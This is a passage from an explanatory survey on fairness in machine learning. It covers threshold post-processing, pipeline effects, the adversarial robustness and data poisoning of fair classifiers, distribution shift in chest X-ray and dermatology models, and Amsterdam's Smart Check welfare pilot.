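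A recent challenge is strongest on images. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* trains a model to prepare it for group thresholds. The training reshapes the model's internal features so that people whose decisions depend on the strictness of the fairness requirement score close to the strictest threshold. Relaxing the requirement slightly then recovers more of the lost accuracy. The study measured demographic parity on two collections of face photographs (CelebA and UTKFace) and on Adult and COMPAS. Its main measure is the area that a method's results cover on the accuracy-fairness chart, where a larger area is better.

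| Dataset | Group thresholds alone | Reshaped features, then thresholds | Best in-processing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| UTKFace | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Adult | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Thresholds alone did worse than the best in-processing method on three of the four datasets. But the averages cover only five runs, and on Adult the gain from reshaping the features is well within the variation between runs. The in-processing methods with the highest scores also produced very poor models at some settings, which this measure does not penalise. On a second measure that does, thresholds alone beat every in-processing method on all four datasets.

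Group thresholds on exact risks are the best possible rule for demographic parity, so the gains from reshaping must come from imperfections in the scores. Each method trained its own model, so some of the gain may reflect better scores, and unprocessing would show whether it does. The results are a good reason not to extend Cruz and Hardt's conclusion to images, but they do not overturn it for tabular data.

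*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) extends post-processing to more definitions of fairness. The method searches for the best combination of true and false positive rates that each group's scores allow, then changes as few decisions as possible to match it. On COMPAS and the folktables income data, it approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at the same time, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

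*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that, when precision must be equal across groups, the best decision rule may set an upper limit on the scores it accepts in a group. A bank following such a rule would lend to the group's weaker applicants and refuse its strongest ones.

### Steps that nobody meant as fairness interventions

Developers make many other choices that affect who gets a favourable decision. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) describes cleaning data and merging datasets as frequent sources of bias. *FairPrep* (2019) argues that tests of fairness methods should cover how developers fill in missing values, rescale features and tune models, because much research looks only at training and deployment.

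**Data cleaning.** *The Cost of Representation by Subset Repairs* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Guha, Khan and colleagues that automated data cleaning can make model-based decisions less fair. Filters that delete unusual records could be one cause. If 95% of a bank's records describe group A, a filter will base its definition of usual mainly on A and may delete accurate records on group B.

**Missing values.** Suppose the bank can't place half of B's applicants in a band because their data is missing, and that these 250 people are typical of B. If the bank fills the gaps with B's average, a 0.4 chance of repaying, it refuses them all. If it uses the typical record of its past borrowers, whose chance of repaying was above 0.5, it approves them all.

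| How the bank fills the gaps | Repayers approved in A | Repayers approved in B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of group B | 83% | 25% | 67.5% |
| Typical past borrower | 83% | 75% | 62.5% |

The bank could build a better model than either of these two if it collected the missing information, and that model would be right 70% of the time. A researcher who compared only these two models would see a trade-off between equal opportunity and accuracy.

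**Feature selection.** Removing the sensitive characteristic did not reliably make models fairer in tests by Lamba and colleagues. Kamiran and Calders explain that other features can stand in for it. Removing it can also reduce accuracy. In the student support programme, hiding whether students were older than usual for their grade moderately lowered precision. Adding features can work better, as it did in the property tax case.

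**Tuning.** Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings, called hyperparameters, and keep the most accurate one. Lamba and colleagues instead picked models for fairness, trying eight levels of strictness that ranged from tolerating a fivefold disparity to tolerating none. For housing inspections, none of the eight reduced the disparity. The method can find a fair model only if one is among those already trained.

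Developers may compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, by deleting some of its internal connections (pruning) or storing its numbers less precisely. Small changes in scores can matter if many people are near a threshold. Suppose the bank approves 300 people in each group, including everyone in B with a score of at least 0.4. Compression then lowers the scores of the 150 people at 0.4 to 0.39. The bank now refuses them, so its approval rate in B falls from 60% to 30%. But its overall accuracy rises from 66% to 69%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that compression had improved the model.

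### Why the effects do not add up

A later step in the pipeline can undo an earlier fairness correction. Kamiran and Calders' example has ten job applicants, including two men with identical records and two women with identical records. Suppose a developer reweighs the data, which gives men and women the same weighted acceptance rate of 60%, and then runs a program that deletes duplicates. The program removes one accepted man and one rejected woman. The weighted rate falls to 53% for men and rises to 69% for women, so the data favour women by 16 points. If the developer deletes the duplicates before computing the weights, both rates are 62.5%.

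*Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) found the same kind of effect. It added duplicates and deliberately corrupted records to two datasets, then applied three steps: removing the corrupted records, removing the duplicates and mitigating bias. The two removal steps improved accuracy when used alone, and bias mitigation improved fairness. Using all three gave a better balance overall, but neither accuracy nor fairness was as high as the best individual step had achieved. On the dataset that compared men and women, mitigating bias first gave less fair results than mitigating it last.

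The output of one step may also be unsuitable for the next. Lamba and colleagues needed ranked lists for their four programmes, so they left out Fairlearn, which contains the exponentiated gradient method but returns yes-or-no answers. A programme with 500 places and 2,000 "yes" answers would have to choose among them at random, which would considerably reduce precision. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), Cruz and Hardt's software also takes in scores and returns yes-or-no answers, so it would have the same problem.

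Lamba and colleagues found that adding group thresholds to models already treated with other fairness methods made the results fairer, but these combinations performed no better than thresholds alone. They also trained a separate model for each group before setting thresholds, which worked about as well as thresholds alone in three of the four programmes. In the fourth, housing inspections, precision fell considerably and the disparity reversed direction, probably because splitting a dataset of only 4,593 properties left too few examples for each model.

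A person often makes the final decision, and Lamba and colleagues warn that fair recommendations may not lead to fair outcomes, because doctors, case workers and school administrators can overrule them. Suppose the bank's model recommends 300 loans in each group, and its loan officers reject 5% of the recommendations in A and 20% in B. The bank then makes 285 loans in A and 240 in B, and the approval rates differ by 9 points even though the model satisfies demographic parity. Some people may also benefit less from the help they are offered. A school may offer after-school tutoring to the right students, but those who work or look after relatives in the afternoon may be unable to attend.

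## Does enforcing fairness make a model easier to attack?

Enforcing fairness can make a model either easier or harder to attack, because it usually moves the decision threshold. When a bank moves its threshold for approving loans, for example, it can change how many applicants are just below it and could get a loan by slightly overstating their income. Enforcing fairness can also change how much influence each training record has on the model, which matters if someone has tampered with the data.

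### How a fairer boundary can be easier to cross

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one answer to another. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that equalising performance across groups can move this boundary closer to many examples, so that smaller changes to those examples flip the model's answer. Their theory covers a classifier that uses a single number to tell two equally common classes apart. The classes are also the groups, so fairness here means the same error rate on both.

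For example, suppose the number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in a compact class, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in a spread-out class. The classifier assigns everything above a threshold to the spread-out class. An attacker can shift any example's number by up to 0.5 in either direction. The formulas Tran and colleagues derive give three different thresholds, depending on the aim.

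| Aim | Threshold | Errors in compact class | Errors in spread-out class | Compact class under attack | Spread-out class under attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 22.7% | 26.8% |
| Fewest errors without an attack | 1.42 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 1.74 | 4.1% | 26.4% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

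The most accurate threshold makes more mistakes on the spread-out class. To equalise the error rates, the threshold has to move towards the centre of the compact class, where examples are densely packed, so more of them lie within 0.5 of it. The attack adds about 11 points to the fair rule's average error rate and about 9 to the most accurate rule's. It also makes the fair rule's error rates unequal again. The most robust threshold lies in the opposite direction, away from the dense region.

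Tran and colleagues call the conflict unavoidable, but their proof depends on one class being more spread out than the other. If both had the same spread, all three thresholds would be at the midpoint. Groups of loan applicants also differ from the classes a model is trying to tell apart. A fairness requirement could move a group's threshold to where few applicants are near it, which would make the model harder to attack.

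The researchers then trained neural networks on three sets of images: UTKFace (photographs of faces), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The classes again served as groups, which were ethnicities or age bands in UTKFace. During training, the researchers penalised differences between each group's average loss and the overall average. Loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A heavier penalty made the groups' results more equal, but it raised the overall error rate and sharply reduced the average distance to the boundary.

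In a test on UTKFace, the share of predictions that an attack changed from correct to wrong was up to 9% larger for the fair models. Judging by the wording, this is probably a relative increase, which would raise a share of 20% to about 22%. Fair models also make more mistakes without an attack, but this measure excludes those mistakes, so they do not explain the increase.

The proposed remedy is a different loss function. Under the usual log loss, the penalty for a mistake keeps growing as an example gets further onto the wrong side of the boundary. A few extreme examples can therefore dominate a group's average, and the fairness penalty may move the boundary a long way to accommodate them. The ramp loss stops growing at 1:

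loss = min(1, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)))

Here y is the true class, either 1 or −1, and f(x) is the model's score. If y is 1 and f(x) is −5, the ramp loss is 1 and the log loss is about 5. Fair classifiers trained with the ramp loss made fewer errors under attack than those trained with unbounded losses, though Tran and colleagues claim only that the ramp loss eases the conflict between fairness and robustness.

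### Corrupted training data

Attackers can also tamper with the data a model learns from, which is known as data poisoning. Small groups are the easiest to distort. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, consider an attacker who controls a share α of the training data. For a group that makes up a share r of the population, the attacker can change the approval rate that a given rule appears to have by at most

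α / ((1 − α)r + α)

If α is 1%, the limit is 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, but 17 points for a group that makes up 5%. An unconstrained model loses little accuracy by ignoring a small group whose data is distorted, but one that has to equalise the groups' rates must adjust to the distortion, perhaps by making worse decisions about everyone else.

*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tests this on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, with equalized odds as the fairness requirement. In the milder version of the attack, the attacker chooses which records to add to the training data, but can add only genuine records with their original labels. The table shows the results on COMPAS when the added records amount to a tenth of the clean data. The difference in error rates between Black and white defendants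 is calculated separately for people who reoffended and people who did not, and the gap is the larger of the two.

| Model | Gap on test data, no attack | Gap on test data, strongest sampling attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Exponentiated gradient, gap of at most 0.01 in training | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Group thresholds, no gap in training | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Both fairness-constrained models ended up less fair than the unconstrained one, and the model with the stricter constraint was the least fair. They also lost more accuracy. When the added records amounted to a fifth of the clean data, the constrained models were barely more accurate than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Most of the harmful records came from the smallest combination of group and outcome. The attack hurt the minority more in the unconstrained model, but it hurt the majority more in the constrained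 models because they lowered their performance on the majority to match the distorted group.

These attacks may be stronger than a real attacker could manage. Chang and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the clean training data, the type of model and the fairness requirement. They also removed hard-to-predict cases from the clean data before the experiment, because models otherwise did only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer.

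In their earlier result, where equal opportunity helped a bank recover from biased records, Blum and Stangl assumed that errors randomly affected the records of borrowers who repay. But an attacker can choose which records to corrupt. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that in some situations an attacker can force any learning method to produce an overly biased classifier, no matter how much data the method has. The excess bias is greater when the protected groups are small.

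Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues partly avoided this result by sometimes replacing the classifier's prediction with a weighted coin toss. With demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is then at most proportional to α, as it is without any fairness requirement. With equal opportunity, the loss can grow with the square root of α, which is 10% when α is 1%. With equalized odds, an attacker can still cause a large loss by corrupting very little data. These results assume unlimited data and at least one available classifier that is truly fair.

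The same problem arises when several organisations train a model together. *Fairis* (2026) points out that a dishonest participant can exploit a rule for combining the organisations' contributions fairly.

### What adversarial training does to different groups

The standard defence against altered inputs is adversarial training. For each training example, the computer searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, it looks for the model f that minimises

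E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], with the maximum taken over every δ no larger than ε

where L is the loss. The search usually takes several small steps, a procedure called projected gradient descent.

Adversarial training can benefit some classes much more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each of its ten classes. Under attack, the network correctly classified 67% of automobiles but only 17% of cats. Without an attack, it correctly classified 93% of automobiles and 65% of cats.

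An ordinary network got every image wrong under the same attack, so adversarial training helped with both classes. But it protected cats less than cars, and it raised the error rate on unaltered images by 23.5 points for cats and only 4.3 points for cars. Cats were already among the hardest classes for the ordinary network.

In the one-dimensional example, moving from the most accurate threshold to the most robust one cuts errors in the compact class from 7.8% to 4.1% but raises them in the spread-out class from 21.5% to 26.4%. Xu and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for data with many dimensions. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) found that training against larger alterations widens the gap in robust accuracy between classes.

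Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fair Robust Learning, limits how far each class's error rate can exceed the average, both with and without an attack. It handles ordinary mistakes and successful attacks separately, because giving a class more weight to reduce one also affects the other.

Cats and cars are object classes, so these results do not show that adversarial training harms any group of people. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) studied groups of people in *Fairness Through Robustness*, but in networks with ordinary training. They estimated how far each correctly classified face was from the decision boundary and compared the groups. When networks predicted age from UTKFace photographs, Black people's photographs tended to be easier to attack in every network tested, while Asian people's tended to be harder. For some age bands, the direction of the difference depended on the network.

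These gaps arose without any defence or fairness requirement. Some were already visible after one pass through the face data in networks pretrained on other images, so they probably came from the pretraining. Nanda and colleagues also constructed an example of two classifiers, both 100% accurate. The first leaves 70% of one subgroup and 30% of another vulnerable to attack, and the second leaves 30% of each vulnerable. Standard fairness tests use only a model's outputs, so they cannot distinguish these classifiers. Choosing the second would make robustness more equal without reducing accuracy.

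### Pursuing fairness and robustness together

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) combined adversarial training with a limit on the gap between men's and women's average scores on the Adult dataset. Their attack altered six numerical features, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. The table gives averages over three runs of a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The gap in the table is the difference between the shares of men and women the model predicts are high earners.

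| Training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Gap, no attack | Gap, attacked | Correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points | 18.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points | 3.3% |
| Adversarial with fairness limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points | 3.0% |

Adversarial training stopped the attack from widening the gap but left the original gap almost unchanged. Adding the fairness limit roughly halved the gap and lowered balanced accuracy by about 3 points, with or without an attack. The fairness limit did not make the model easier to attack, since the attack flipped a slightly smaller share of correct predictions than before. Logistic regression, a simpler model, showed the same pattern.

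Rivas and Frank did not test a fairness limit without adversarial training, so their result does not refute Tran and colleagues. Their attack was also fairly simple, and they used one dataset. The gap narrowed partly because the model predicted fewer men to be high earners. Without an attack, the share of men predicted to be high earners fell by 6.4 percentage points, while the share of women rose by only 1.8.

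Fairness and robustness have conflicted more clearly on images. When Tran and colleagues combined adversarial training with their fairness penalty on UTKFace, stronger adversarial training moved examples further from the decision boundary, while a heavier fairness penalty moved them closer. *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers* gave some classes more weight in training to make results more equal, and found that this reduced both accuracy and robustness.

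Reviews can make such conflicts seem more common than they are. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes harm in both directions and acknowledges that positive interactions exist, but deliberately focuses on negative ones.

Fairness and robustness can support each other when an attack targets fairness itself. A model that looks fair on unaltered data can become extremely unfair under such an attack. In *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, Chai and Wang (2023) widened the gap in true positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86 by slightly altering photographs in CelebA.

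In the loan example, an attacker who wants to widen the gap in approval rates would raise scores in A and lower them in B. An attacker who wants to cause errors would lower repayers' scores and raise defaulters' scores. Both attacks push scores in the same direction for repayers in B and defaulters in A, so a defence against one also helps against the other. They push in opposite directions for repayers in A and defaulters in B, and for these people Chai and Wang prove weaker guarantees that depend on how closely their records resemble those of people in the other group.

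In experiments on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and CelebA, adversarial training aimed at accuracy also made fairness more stable under attack, and adding a fairness method improved that stability further. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025) develops the same argument. The argument is compatible with Tran and colleagues' findings, because a defence can protect both accuracy and fairness even if imposing fairness on an undefended model makes it easier to attack.

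Individual fairness is more closely related to robustness, since both limit how much a decision can change when the input changes a little. Suppose an applicant with a 0.48 chance of repaying inflates their income and appears to have a 0.52 chance. The bank's threshold would turn a certain refusal into a certain approval, while the lottery that satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition would raise the applicant's chance of approval only from 48% to 52%. The lottery provides this protection but is much less accurate than the threshold.

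Robustness and individual fairness also differ in how they measure similarity. Robustness usually depends on how much someone alters the record, while individual fairness depends on what matters for the task. Changing only an applicant's recorded sex may be a large alteration to the record but irrelevant to repayment. A model may give the same answer after that change, but an inflated income could still fool it.

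Developers of newer models that combine images and text must also choose when to add a defence. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that a brief round of adversarial training made CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, perform much worse on unaltered images. Using adversarial training from the start largely avoided this loss and made the model much more robust. Given Xu and colleagues' results, such losses are worth checking for each group separately.

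The experiments described above used public benchmarks and attacks staged by researchers, so they do not measure how often deployed systems face this conflict. A bank could estimate its own exposure by counting, before and after a fairness adjustment, how many applicants in each group could cross the threshold by plausibly misstating their income.

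## Do fairness and accuracy survive when the data change?

Distribution shift can affect both fairness and accuracy even when nobody attacks the model, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner. In tests on chest X-rays, the models that performed best at one hospital also tended to perform best elsewhere, but the fairest models at one hospital were often not the fairest elsewhere.

### How a fair threshold stops being fair

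In the original loan example, the bank can satisfy equal opportunity by approving 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay. In group B, this means approving everyone with at least a 0.4 chance of repaying. Suppose the bank applies this rule in a region where group A's applicants are the same as before, but only 30% of group B would repay instead of 40%. The effect on fairness and accuracy depends on how group B has changed.

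B's applicants may be poorer, with nobody in the 0.8 band, 50 people at 0.6, 150 at 0.4 and 300 at 0.2. In that case, applicants in each band still repay at the same rate as before. Alternatively, B may contain fewer repayers and more defaulters, with each type spread across the bands in the same proportions as before.

| Applicants in B | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
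|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original region | 40% | 80% | 47% | 64% |
| More people in low bands | 30% | 60% | 31% | 66% |
| Fewer repayers, same spread across bands | 30% | 80% | 47% | 61% |

If more people in B fall into low bands, the rule becomes more accurate in B but violates equal opportunity, because it still approves 80% of A's repayers but no longer 80% of B's. If B instead has fewer repayers, spread across the bands as before, the rule still satisfies equal opportunity but becomes less accurate.

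The inputs can also change while people's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the new region's credit bureau does not record rent payments, so half of B's repayers in the 0.4 band drop to 0.2. The true positive rate in B then falls from 80% to 65%, although just as many people would repay.

### Why fairness fails to transfer

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris et al., 2022) sets out when fairness and accuracy each carry over to new data. Let V be the model's inputs and S the place where the bank or hospital uses the model.

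- The error rate among people with the same inputs stays the same if Y is independent of S given V.
- The gap in demographic parity stays the same if V is independent of S given G.
- The gap in equalized odds stays the same if V is independent of S given Y and G.

If B's applicants move into lower bands, only the condition for error rates holds. If there are instead fewer repayers but their spread stays the same, only the condition for equalized odds holds.

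Real changes can violate all three conditions at once. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on US patients, but by as much as 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

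Schrouff and colleagues compared the two populations one step at a time to find out what had changed. The Colombian patients were older. After the researchers reweighted the data to match age and sex, three skin conditions still differed in frequency. After they matched the conditions too, the photographs still differed. The researchers call this combination of differences a compound shift.

Their second experiment shows that a fairness correction can widen the gap between groups when the data change. They trained a model on patients in a hospital's general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. Adjusting the outputs for equalized odds between age groups almost eliminated the gap in the general units but increased it from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units. A likely reason is that the original model worked relatively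 badly for people aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the cardiac units, so a correction in their favour would have widened the gap there.

According to Schrouff and colleagues, correcting a model on its original population guarantees fairness in another population mostly when the two differ only in their mix of demographic groups. Another remedy is to use only inputs that meet the conditions above, but this would leave the model in the intensive care example with no inputs. Their tests can detect a change but can miss one when samples are small, so finding no change does not show that a model is safe to use elsewhere.

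### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from Boston, each to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any finding. For each of these four tasks, they compared groups by age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. They used six training methods, with 12 settings per method and three random starts per setting. They then tested the networks on five other datasets from the US, Spain and Vietnam.

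The main measure of unfairness was the difference between groups in the share of ill patients that a network missed. On the Boston data, ordinary networks for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. Among networks for detecting the absence of any finding, however, those with smaller gaps also had lower precision and larger differences in calibration between groups.

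These gains in fairness often failed to carry over. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere. Fairness carried over better in the other eight, and the correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when patients were compared by age.

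Using a model at a different hospital can create a gap between groups by changing its error rate more for one than for another. In a separate test, a network trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays missed illness about equally often in women and men there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it missed rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Developers usually have to choose a model before they see data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight ways of choosing one from the Boston results alone, considering only networks with good overall performance. Choosing the network whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographic groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, DANN produced the smallest average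 gaps elsewhere. It trains a network to make patients' groups hard for a second network to predict from its internal features.

These comparisons are less certain than their p-values suggest. One p-value is about 10⁻⁹⁴, which is too small to come from a rank test on the 42 combinations of dataset, task and characteristic that the researchers averaged over. It probably comes from their 1,000 random resamples of those 42 results, and resampling adds no new hospitals. Only one of the outside datasets recorded race, so the findings on race depend on a single change of dataset, from Boston to Stanford.

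Overall performance can also drop in a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly identify as healthy) on data from outside the institutions where they were built.

### Other states and later years

Ding and colleagues used folktables to study similar changes in the data for models that predict who earns more than $50,000. They set thresholds to achieve demographic parity by race in one state, then applied the model in the other 49. Both its accuracy and its parity gap varied substantially between states. The loss of accuracy from enforcing parity within a state also varied, from less than 1% to nearly 5%.

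Training and adjusting a separate model for each state gave a nationwide accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 79.2% for a single national model. Both approaches came within one percentage point of parity, and enforcing parity lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points in each. The state models' advantage came from local training, since training by state raised accuracy about as much when there was no fairness requirement.

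Models trained on data from 2014 became slightly less accurate each year through 2018, but their parity gaps hardly changed, with or without a fairness adjustment. This fits the results of Rodolfa and colleagues, whose adjustments still worked on later cohorts. However, the US economy grew throughout the period from 2014 to 2018, so the result may not hold in a recession.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

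Amsterdam's Smart Check model shows how fairness can fail to carry over to new data even when developers take great care. The city began designing it in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find problems in a larger share of them, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

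The city gave unusually full access to journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals, as Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, which did not match practice from the start. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The labels also depended on investigators' judgement, so they may have been biased.

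The city mainly measured fairness by the share of all members of each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

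The city responded by reweighting the training data, much as Kamiran and Calders proposed. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct gaps between other groups, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

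Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. An employee would still check each flagged application before a full investigation began. In March 2022, a council representing benefit recipients had called for the project to stop, partly because it thought analysing everyone's data was disproportionate when few applications were fraudulent.

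The pilot ran from April to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The biases had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than before, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' flags.

The city's own account is more favourable. According to the municipal website openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported because they published the figures behind it. However, those figures came from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

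The mismatch in base rates probably explains why the model flagged too many people, which a higher threshold could have fixed, but it does not explain why the bias changed direction. The figures for the original model imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in that data deserved investigation. Suppose reweighting had made the model wrongly flag 15% of all applicants in each group. If the share who deserved investigation then fell to 10% in both groups, with false positive rates unchanged, the model would wrongly flag about 25% of Dutch applicants and 34% of non-Dutch ones. In the pilot, however, it wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants than of non-Dutch ones.

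Other changes in the applicants may have caused the reversal, or it may have been partly due to chance. For example, if the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, the rate for women would be 22% higher. A difference that large would occur nearly one time in five even if the model treated both sexes equally.

In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but that would have exposed more applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them. Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026) that people can only really establish that discrimination exists after it has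 happened.

The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had analyzed and found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Training for the worst-served group

Amsterdam balanced its model for one set of past cases. Another approach is to prepare for changes in the population by making the model as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst. This is the aim of group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which looks for the model f that minimises

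max over g of E[L(f(X), Y) | G = g]

where L is the loss. In practice, the computer gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses after every training step, so their examples count for more in the next step. Developers need to know people's groups during training but not afterwards. Unlike a requirement of equal error rates, this objective gives no reward for making results worse for the better-served group. That group may still lose out as a side effect.

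The exam example from Dutta and colleagues shows the effect on average accuracy. In it, the most accurate pass mark is 2 for advantaged candidates and 2.5 for disadvantaged ones. Suppose an employer has to use the same pass mark for everyone, and 10% of candidates are disadvantaged.

| Pass mark | Errors, advantaged | Errors, disadvantaged | Average error, 10% disadvantaged | Average error, 70% disadvantaged |
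|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.08 (lowest average error) | 2.3% | 8.4% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| 2.5 (lowest error for worst-served group) | 3.7% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

Protecting the disadvantaged group raises the average error by about 1 point in the original population. If disadvantaged candidates later make up more than about 44% of the total, the higher pass mark becomes the more accurate choice overall.

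If only the sizes of the groups change, Group DRO guarantees that the average loss in the new population will not exceed the worst group's loss in the old one, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The guarantee fails if the exam changes or if qualified people in one group start to score differently.

The loss of average accuracy can be small, depending on how much the best models for each group differ. In the Boston X-ray tests, group DRO was among the methods that closed the age gap in detecting enlarged hearts while keeping a similar AUROC. But hospitals differ in much more than their mix of patients, and on the outside datasets DANN left smaller gaps on average than group DRO.

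### When a fairness requirement improves accuracy elsewhere

A fairness requirement can make a model more accurate in a new place if it stops the model from relying on a pattern that exists only in the old one. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of older and younger patients, and 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have a disease. At any age, a sign appears on the X-rays of 75% of patients who have the disease and 25% of those who don't.

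The most accurate rule ignores the X-ray and flags every older patient and no younger ones. It is right 80% of the time but misses every ill younger patient. The most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds uses only the sign and is right 75% of the time, so requiring equalized odds lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points.

At a second hospital, half the patients in each age group have the disease. The rule based on age is now right only 50% of the time, while the fair rule is still right 75% of the time.

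This gain occurs only if the sign works equally well at both hospitals and the link between age and disease is weaker at the second one. If 90% of older patients and 10% of younger patients at the second hospital were ill, the age rule would be right 90% of the time and the fair rule still only 75%. The same reasoning applies when a fairness requirement offsets label bias, because the model learns from biased records but has to predict true outcomes.

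The X-ray results support part of this argument. Networks that revealed less about patients' groups tended to be fairer in new hospitals, but this does not show that they were more accurate there. Yang and colleagues also warn against removing a characteristic that affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer. Developers therefore need to know whether a link between group and outcome will persist in a new hospital, which they cannot learn from the first hospital's data alone.

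## Why does the answer depend on which measures are used?

Two researchers can disagree about whether the same model is fair, or whether making it fairer reduced its accuracy, because they use different measures. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applied several fairness measures to the same models and data, and found that the conclusions about fairness changed with the measure, the decision threshold and the definition of the groups. Some of these disagreements are mathematically unavoidable.

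### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

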